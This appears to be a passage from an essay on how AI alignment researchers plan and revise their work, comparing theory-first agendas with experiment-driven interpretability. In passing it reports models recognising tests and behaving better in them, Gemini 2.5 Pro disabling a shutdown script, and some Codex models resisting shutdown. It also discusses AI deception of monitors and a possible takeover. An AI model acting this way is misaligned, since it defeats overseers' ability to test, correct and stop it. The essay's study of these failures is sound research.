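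His most important assumption is that large language models will stop improving before they reach human-level general ability as he defines it. He makes the same joke about this in both the 2024 and 2025 reviews, admitting that progress hasn't levelled off yet and adding, "But any day now, right?" He has given no date by which progress should level off, so there is no year in which readers could say he was wrong.

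Byrnes also has an argument for his work that needs much less confidence. Nobody knows which kind of AI will reach human level first, and very few people are preparing for the brain-like kind. Suppose that 10 researchers are preparing for brain-like AI and 1,000 for AI based on language models, and that the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already there. If brain-like AI has a 20% chance of coming first and language models have the other 80%, an extra person is worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 on brain-like AI and 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008 on language models, or 25 times as much on brain-like AI. The two values are about equal if the chance of brain-like AI coming first is only 1%. With these invented numbers, Byrnes could be badly wrong about language models and still be right about where to work. But unless he states a probability, nobody can tell how close he is to the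 point where he should switch.

He rarely states probabilities in these reviews. In a footnote about his odds of catastrophe, he compares the situation to a film that is 75% over, in which the hero has lost all his powers and the audience wonders how the writers will fix it. He measures progress mainly by what he has learned and published. Throughout 2025, he kept a list of things he had learned that year, and it became quite long. This is a good way to keep up morale, but almost any year of hard work would produce such a list, whether or not the problem was worth working on. He would learn more by also listing what he had expected to understand by now and still didn't.

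One reviewer of the 2024 post, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, didn't expect Byrnes to find a description of human motivation that programmers could write directly into an AI, but valued the research for two other reasons. A theory of agents has to cover humans before it can define what it means to align an AI with them, and an AI may need a few facts about people, such as roughly how much computing a brain does, before it can learn their values. This is some evidence, from somebody who didn't choose the project, that it would help with more than one plan.

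### Plans with a list of what is missing

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, marked the gaps in his plan unusually clearly. In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), he plans to work out how an AI could learn human values before anyone builds a superintelligence. He sketches a method that assumes unlimited computing power, then lists the steps it requires that nobody knows how to do, which he calls "miracles".

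In the sketch, an AI builds a huge number of models that predict people's behaviour by attributing values to them. It scores the models, uses the best ones to judge possible futures, and adjusts the scoring rules to fit how people want to be understood. For example, a smoker's behaviour suggests a desire for cigarettes, but the smoker may want to be understood as having an addiction. The missing steps include deciding which apparent preferences are biases, expressing values in terms of everyday life instead of fundamental physics, and translating between the AI's concepts and human ones.

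The last two are close to the problem of abstraction, so Steiner's list gives Wentworth's choice some support from a researcher with a different plan. The support isn't independent, because Steiner had read the first edition of *The Plan* and thanked Wentworth for feedback. The list would still be useful for a yearly review, in which Steiner could say which steps he had solved, broken into smaller ones or found to be impossible. He suggests almost exactly this as a "game" for other researchers. A reader objected to calling every unsolved problem a miracle, but Steiner wanted the word as a reminder not to lose sight of these problems.

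He also named some things that would change his plans. Experiments that looked doomed from the start would reduce his trust in the agenda, and if timelines were very short, he would favour trying to keep humans in control and hoping for the best. He gave a 50% interval of 2031 to 2049 for the arrival of superintelligent AI, but didn't say how short "very short" was. Wentworth's threshold of 18 to 24 months is much easier to apply, though it is hard to know when it has passed.

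Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of how agents learn, found a gap in part of her agenda within about a year of publishing it. She had proposed that an AI could learn a person's values by giving them advice and treating the advice as probably useful if they permanently changed their behaviour. To stop the AI from manipulating people, she limited it to advice that a human might give. She later judged this insufficient, because the AI could still present only the arguments in favour of something. Even if each argument was ordinary, someone who heard no others could make a bad decision.

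Steiner's post identifies another assumption in Kosoy's work. One of her schemes lets an AI learn from a person and hand risky choices back to them, but it assumes the person can avoid mistakes that cause permanent harm, which real people can't always do. Kosoy treated the advice scheme's weakness as a technical problem and repaired it within the same programme, and she was still publishing on that programme in April 2023, when she posted a status report. LessWrong's *Research agendas* list shows an estimated reading time of 55 minutes and 13 comments for the report, compared with seven minutes and 40 comments for Byrnes's agenda update from August 2021. Many things affect the number of comments, but a planner who wants criticism should probably also publish a short version.

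### A plan its author withdrew

The pseudonymous writer mesaoptimizer published a plan, *My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk*, in 2023 and added a note on 30 June that year saying that it contained several errors of reasoning. Its title now begins with "[outdated]".

The author expected only US regulation to slow AI down much and, as an Indian citizen with stronger technical than diplomatic skills, saw no way to influence it. The author therefore chose alignment research, planning to do original work, explain other people's, look for flaws in it, and give practical help to researchers who needed it. The main obstacles were visas and funding, and the author put the chance of ending up almost unable to contribute at 5%. The author also planned to follow Wentworth's agenda, despite not knowing what research Wentworth was actually doing.

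The forecast was specific enough to be proven wrong. The author gave a normal distribution for the arrival of superintelligence, with a mean 2.5 years away, "around 2025-01-01", and a standard deviation of half a year. That date doesn't match the 2.5 years, because the author said in the comments that the estimate had fallen from four years to 2.5 after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The mean should therefore have been September 2025 or later. Even with a mean of September 2025, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a superintelligence would be less than 1%, and nobody has built one so far.

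The withdrawal is hard to learn from. The author no longer endorsed the reasoning but wrote that the claims about the world hadn't changed radically. The author didn't identify the errors, so a reader can't tell whether they affected the timelines, the choice of research or something minor. Someone who drops their reasons for a conclusion but keeps the conclusion should say what now supports it.

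The comments are more useful. One reader asked what had changed since GPT-4, and mesaoptimizer answered that a new view of how easily AI could improve itself mattered more than GPT-4's abilities. Another asked why interpretability wasn't among the priorities. While answering, mesaoptimizer noticed that it could help people detect and correct an AI's unintended goals, a use they said they "haven't really thought about" before. They still didn't want to work on it, but they could now explain why better.

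### When colleagues find the mistake

Byrnes had similar help from his coworker Seth Herd, whom he credits with catching a critical mistake in a draft of two 2025 posts on social instincts. This led him to rethink and rewrite them completely. He also says that one reader's patient, sceptical questions led directly to a post on what would happen if people trained an AI to want them to press a reward button. Each year he invites people to tell him he should spend his time differently, but the comments seem to have been mostly about his ideas rather than his priorities.

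Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained even more clearly how he found a mistake. In a 2023 talk, he presented his favourite plan for aligning powerful AI if it arrived soon. He imagined a company that had nearly built an AI capable of transforming the economy and that expected somebody else's AI to cause a catastrophe if the company did nothing.

The company would probably train the AI on a cheap task such as predicting internet text, then reward it for answers that people rated highly. Shlegeris saw two main ways for this to go wrong. The AI might know something about the consequences of its answers that the raters didn't, or it might behave well only until it had power, like the daughters who flattered King Lear until he gave them his kingdom. Shlegeris proposed using AIs to help the raters, and testing the AI in situations where it believed it had a real chance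 to take over. Lear could have run a similar test by pretending to hand over the kingdom and watching what his daughters did.

When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added that his attitude to the plan's risks had been "way too blasé". He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He had lost sight of how terrible that was, partly because it felt low after he had believed the risk was much higher and spent a lot of time arguing with people who still did.

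He called writing the talk a great exercise but said he had realized his error mostly by talking to Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes. Barnes was working on safety standards for AI companies, and he thought his plan probably wouldn't meet the standards she wanted. He had compared the plan with even worse outcomes, while Barnes had a separate idea of what would be acceptable.

His view of his own job had also kept him from seeing the problem. In the talk, he said he was trying to make a critical period of one or two years go well, and he treated trouble outside that period as someone else's responsibility. Wentworth's advice to plan only what you control leads naturally to this attitude. It helps a plan describe accurately who will do what, but it can also make a preventable situation seem fixed. After the talk, Shlegeris became more hopeful that people could persuade companies to be more careful,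 for instance by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. He thought it plausible that they should aim for a total takeover risk of about 1%.

### A community's plan, two years later

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) describes a plan that many people had shared, as its author understood it in mid-2024. AI companies would buy time by promising to pause if tests showed that their models had become dangerous. Researchers would get useful work out of AIs that were powerful but still manageable, using whatever safety techniques worked on them. People would then use this extra labour to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The last step had received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it".

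The author believes that the community largely carried out the plan. It invested heavily in Anthropic, in testing models for dangerous abilities, and in safety techniques for current systems. This makes the disappointing results more informative than Wentworth's missed deadline in 2022, which he could attribute partly to spending his time elsewhere. If people followed the plan and still didn't get the results they expected, they should look for the fault in its assumptions.

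Several of those assumptions were about other people. The companies' voluntary promises were weaker than the author had hoped, and even Anthropic loosened its own. The US government became openly hostile to AI safety. AI also progressed fast enough that the author couldn't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. None of the ambitious research programmes had been a massive success either. One example in *Have we already lost?* is singular learning theory, which Wentworth had been relying on others to develop.

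The author also worried that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so a mistake in the company's thinking could affect nearly everyone's work. A commenter said it was an exaggeration to claim that the community had no existence independent of Anthropic. But in *Have we already lost?*, the author also counted Anthropic's improved chance of getting and keeping a lead over other companies among the reasons for optimism. One company's success can make the plan more likely to work but also more dependent on that company.

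Another commenter objected that this was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and never of the whole field, and that some people had been working specifically to keep other plans possible. With a personal plan, readers know whose expectations failed, but here even the people involved disagreed about who had held them.

The author was also reconstructing in 2026 what people had assumed in 2024. Someone who knows that voluntary commitments proved weak will naturally think of them when listing the plan's assumptions, and may forget others that turned out to be true. After only a year, Byrnes remembered his own plan as tidier than it had been, and he had a published copy to check. A community that wants to learn from its plans would benefit from having several members write down what they think the plan is, preferably before they know how it turned out.

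### The people who stop posting

People can also record changes of mind without having a plan. A contributor to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?* (2023) had become more optimistic about experimental alignment research and less optimistic about theories of agents. They also thought that steady, competent researchers could now contribute significantly, whereas earlier the field had mostly needed people who could find new directions. But this list of updates doesn't show what the contributor had planned to do before or whether they then did anything different.

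The researchers above are also unusual because they published their plans and left a record that readers can find. People who abandon a plan often stop writing about it. Suppose 20 researchers publish plans and half abandon them within two years. If 80% of those who continue post an update, but only 20% of those who stop do, readers will see eight updates from people who continued and two from people who stopped. They might conclude that four out of five plans survived, when only half did.

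This makes researchers look more persistent than they are, but we can't infer from it whether planning helps. Some of the missing people may have made bad choices and quit the field. Others may have written a plan, noticed that it didn't work, and moved to a better problem within six months, which would be one of the best results the practice could produce. Researchers with excellent plans may also fall silent because they run out of funding. Byrnes has had the same funder since August 2022, while mesaoptimizer was worried about getting a visa.

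*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* describes a related problem in AI safety research fellowships, where social pressure discourages people from admitting confusion. Fellows also need a paper or report to show employers, and "I now understand why my project was a bad idea" is harder to put on a job application. If the same pressures affect people with published plans, those with the most to retract may be the least likely to write a review.

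Surveys of the field don't fully solve this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists "live agendas", based on about an hour's work on each and only public information. Comparing it with the previous year's edition could show which agendas had disappeared, but usually not why. It would be better to take everyone who posted a plan in a given year and contact them all a few years later, including those who never mentioned the plan again. They could say what they worked on next, what made them change, and whether they stopped believing in the plan before they stopped writing about it.

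## The case for choosing problems by experiment

Many good researchers have never written an alignment plan, and some think writing one is a mistake. They believe people learn to choose problems by finishing lots of short projects and seeing which ones worked, so researchers should work forwards from what they can test now. They also think a complete plan would be mostly guesswork in such an immature field.

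One researcher argued this on LessWrong after reading about somebody who had spent weeks looking for plans that covered all of AI safety. The researcher strongly disagreed with the exercise, saying that nobody is going to have a good end-to-end plan for saving the world from AGI. Some people had concluded from Raemon's puzzle sessions that alignment researchers should practise getting complicated things right on the first try. The researcher disliked that lesson and thought the more obvious one was to avoid situations where they have to.

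They compared this to chess. Children in middle-school competitions made a big deal of the touch-move rule, which forced them to plan entirely in their heads. Strong players in a friendly game constantly move the pieces to show each other what would happen several moves later. In their view, keeping a long sequence in mind is mostly a skill for learning a new field, while science advances when people develop better intuitions and ideas. The comparison works as long as people can undo a failed attempt, as chess players can by putting the pieces back, but Wentworth worries that people may get only one attempt with a sufficiently capable AI.

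### What the DeepMind team recommends

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the most detailed recent case for working forwards. Nanda's team published it in December 2025, after giving up on its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team was disappointed with progress towards that goal, and newer models allowed experiments on more interesting questions.

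The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning. It measured success mainly by how closely a limited number of the extracted concepts could reproduce a network's internal activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be or what an improvement meant. The team learned more once it tried to use the concepts. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier using them would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that they weren't useful enough to justify so much work. It therefore changed what it worked on because of its experiments, which Wentworth has not done.

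The team now wants every project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a stepping stone towards AGI going well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested. The proxy task is something researchers can measure on today's models that should track progress towards the North Star. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

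The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at spotting tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being in a test. When the group subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

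Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team sets limits:

- Begin somewhere that looks useful from several points of view, such as the long written reasoning of recent models.
- Fix a period for exploring freely. The team aims for two weeks.
- Stop every few days to ask what the big idea is.
- At the end, find an objective test of the insight, even if it's only a correct prediction about what some change to the model will do.
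- Without a test, move on, or extend the deadline once.

In both kinds of project, researchers should try the simplest methods before inventing new ones.

This still involves a fair amount of planning. In a companion post from Google DeepMind, the team works backwards from several ways interpretability could help. For example, if an AI introduced a security hole into important monitoring code, people would need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because only scheming would be reason to sound the alarm. Researchers therefore need better methods for explaining a single piece of behaviour, and they can start practising now on models that already misbehave.

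Unlike Wentworth's plan, the two posts don't give overall odds of success or an order of work for the next several years. A project needs only one "somewhat plausible story" for how it helps. But the team states the beliefs its approach depends on, including that research should pay off within about ten years. It also expects that, if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. The team concedes that anyone who expects something very different will be less excited about this work.

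The approach also depends on someone already having taste. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. One project with his group began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers tried things for a month or two before they found something interesting. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has great taste and is among the first to look inside new models. Most people have neither advantage. If several rounds of exploration haven't confirmed anything interesting, the team advises considering a project with a fixed task instead.

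### Gliders, beams and towers

Wentworth answered much of this years earlier in *The Plan*, where he argues that repeated experiments help only if people can recognize when one has brought them closer to the goal. A company that measures the wrong thing can keep testing changes to its website and never make a profit. The glider builder in his comparison has the same problem, even if he measures each flight carefully.

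He does want people to experiment, but not mainly on the finished product. Advances in materials and structural engineering took builders from medieval castles to skyscrapers, so he would spend most of his effort studying metals, columns and beams, and very little on test towers. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he gives the same advice to engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. He notes that around that time Galileo miscalculated the breaking strength of a beam, in a book whose physics was largely correct. This example supports the case for experiment a little, since anyone who broke a few beams could have found the mistake.

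Both sides want small experiments that bear on a distant goal, but they disagree about whether anyone knows which ones to run. A beam is a good stand-in for a tower because engineers know roughly what makes towers fall. Wentworth thinks nobody has the equivalent knowledge about superhuman AI. Nanda's team thinks researchers can choose a rough stand-in, keep looking for ways it could mislead them, and replace it when it does.

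The team acknowledges the danger and describes a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a favourable review, treats this as the risk throughout the approach, because a proxy task becomes more likely to drift from the goal as people optimize for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical, arguing that researchers can't pursue understanding and a measured score at the same time, because the score ends up taking priority. One of its examples is a type of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. People can't trace which part of the activity led to the description, and the tool may invent the thoughts they wanted to monitor.

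### What testing caught in 2025

Sonnet 4.5 is a good test of Wentworth's premise, and both sides can cite it. If Anthropic had only trained and tested the model until misbehaviour fell to 0%, it would have stopped with a model that might still misbehave outside tests. Wentworth warned about this kind of problem, which survives because people stop noticing it. But people did notice this one, and they used a very simple experimental method to measure what the tests had missed.

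Researchers already had a theoretical reason to distrust a perfect score. According to Google DeepMind, people had discussed for years the possibility that models would recognize tests, but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025. The 8% is also uncertain. Lindsey's group only partly removed the model's awareness of tests, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the direction they subtracted also represented ideas about good and bad behaviour and subtracting it caused some of the misconduct. Nanda's team doubts that this happened here but considers it important to check.

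The team's own investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was simpler. While working through a set of maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They could explain this model's behaviour without a theory of agents, but the same explanation didn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

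Neither case shows how often testing catches serious failures, because only the failures that somebody caught are on record. Wentworth also argues that if people have missed a problem ten times, they will probably miss it the next ten. Suppose half of all serious faults have a 20% chance of showing up in each round of tests, and the other half never show up. Ten rounds have about a 45% chance of catching a given fault. If they miss it, there is about a 90% chance that it's a fault these tests can't reveal, and ten more rounds have only about a 9% chance of catching it. At that point, people would do better to look for faults in a different way.

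Wentworth agrees with this last point. He counts new ways of detecting problems as worthwhile research because they let trial and error work on problems where it would otherwise fail. By that standard, Lindsey's group did worthwhile research, and they did it by experimenting on a current model.

### Whether somebody else will solve it

Wentworth's other reason for avoiding problems that trial and error can solve is that developers will solve them anyway. This argument is strong for faults that annoy customers, since companies lose money until they fix them. It's weaker for faults that customers can't see, and it holds only if somebody does the work in time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the pragmatic approach to interpretability. Nanda's team reports that new problems keep arising where standard methods work but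 nobody has properly tried them. A researcher who finds a fix nine months sooner, before a company releases two more models, has made a difference. That difference is smaller than solving a problem nobody else would have solved, but the chance of success is usually much better.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, Richard and Rohin argued about what kind of progress to aim for. Richard distrusted asking in advance how research will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. This objection also applies to Wentworth's yearly plans, although Wentworth is pursuing the sort of fundamental science that Richard favours.

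Rohin replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. He thought several current techniques, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they would work. Richard wanted principled work that would let people know this beforehand. He allowed that engineering might reduce the risk without such work, but he thought this would take luck and that the engineering could also easily do harm.

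They also disagreed about whether engineering reduces the risk on average. But much of the choice between theory and experiment depends on how much certainty people need. If a government won't let anybody switch on a superhuman AI until its designers can show it is safe, a good record on proxy tasks won't be enough, and somebody has to develop the theory. If companies are going to switch one on anyway, a technique that probably works is very useful.

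### Working from both ends

Raemon replied to the researcher who had objected to end-to-end plans. He agreed that real plans won't run from end to end, but still wanted people to have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts. He requires his own plans to work backwards from the key problems he thinks people must eventually solve, and forwards through achievable near goals with at least passable feedback. If no such feedback exists yet, he tries to invent some. He warns against taking this too far and mentions Wentworth's report that he wasted time by focusing too much on feedback, presumably on the image editor.

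Under this rule, he plans his current round of work and perhaps the next. He also makes the rest of the agenda as concrete as he can, assuming nothing major changes, and pictures how the finished work would help the world. He expects to revise all of it.

In Baba Is You, the game he used for his planning sessions, he often finds the solution faster by working backwards from the end. Moving the parts of a level that are easy to manipulate gives the player more options, but often not the ones needed to win. In other games, he has made choices that gained him 10 extra units of production, only to reach a stage where he needed 100, which would have required thinking quite differently.

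The game is a little unfair as a model of research, because a puzzle designer may put red herrings in a level on purpose. But researchers face temptations too. Nanda's team noticed that it had a strong bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. Easy experiments on current models are also tempting, because they can lead to publishable papers whether or not the results matter for later models.

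Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 meets both of Raemon's requirements. People will need to test future models that recognize when they are being tested, and his group could see within one project whether its method changed anything. Early research on sparse autoencoders had quick feedback, but only a weak link between the score and the goal. Wentworth's research has a carefully argued link to the goal but much less feedback. Raemon's rule doesn't settle how strong the link or the feedback has to be, and a clever researcher can invent a story connecting almost any experiment to AGI. Researchers should tell the story to somebody outside the project and see whether that person believes it.

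### What a plan costs and who should write one

Planning need not take long. One researcher who accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's invitation to comment on OpenAI's alignment plan spent about a week on a first attempt. Assessing someone else's plan is easier than writing a new one, but in that week the researcher identified six things that had to go right. They judged that OpenAI had dealt adequately with only one, building an AI that could help with alignment research, and had not addressed three at all, including how to decide when it was safe to move on to a more powerful AI.

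A week spent writing a plan is about 2% of a working year. That week is worth spending if it has a one-in-eight chance of preventing two months on a dead end. The plan may do more harm later if the author feels obliged to defend it.

Beginners have less use for a full plan. Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects lasting one to five days each. After that, they should work in one- or two-week sprints, review each one, and switch to something else unless the project is going really well. He tells them not to worry about the quality of their early ideas and to "cheat" by picking an easy starting point, such as extending an existing paper. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests helping with someone else's project, which gives a newcomer experience without a long commitment. Wei's *Practicing AI research*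 treats choosing a topic as a skill learned through practice, like a sport or an instrument.

Somebody who works in two-week sprints can get around 25 results a year, while somebody with a yearly plan revises it once. But few of those results will show whether an idea was worth trying, even if most show whether it worked. Wei likes topics that stand the test of time, which nobody can check in two weeks. Nanda hopes that his advice in *How I Think About My Research Process* will help in "any empirical science with short feedback loops, and possibly even beyond that". Choosing a problem for its relevance to superhuman AI falls under "beyond that", because the feedback is slow. So a beginner should probably start with short projects, write a paragraph about why each one might matter, and write the full plan after finishing several.

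An independent researcher with some experience has much more to gain from a written plan. Nobody assigns them problems or asks why they are still working on one after six months. If they write down at the start what they expect to have by then, they or a friend can ask that question.

A junior member of a team with a set agenda can mostly rely on the leaders' choice of problem, and might get more from spending a week looking for a better proxy task than writing a full plan. They should still note what would make them leave, because the leaders may be wrong, or may change direction as thoroughly as Nanda's team did. The leaders need a full plan more than their staff do, since a bad choice wastes the whole team's time.

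If timelines are short, revising the plan once a year may be too slow. Google DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that AGI is two to five years away, which would leave time for two to five yearly revisions. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave time for perhaps one. Short timelines also favour experiments, because today's models are then better stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A researcher who takes these dates seriously could keep the plan to a page, check it every three months, and list a few events that would require an immediate rewrite, such as a model doing something the plan assumed was years away.

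Wentworth's approach also needs people who work forwards. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he writes that ideally someone would always be putting together a rough solution in case the deadline comes early. Those people will need practice getting rough methods to work on the latest models. Nanda's team gets that practice all the time, while Wentworth has mostly gone back to theory.
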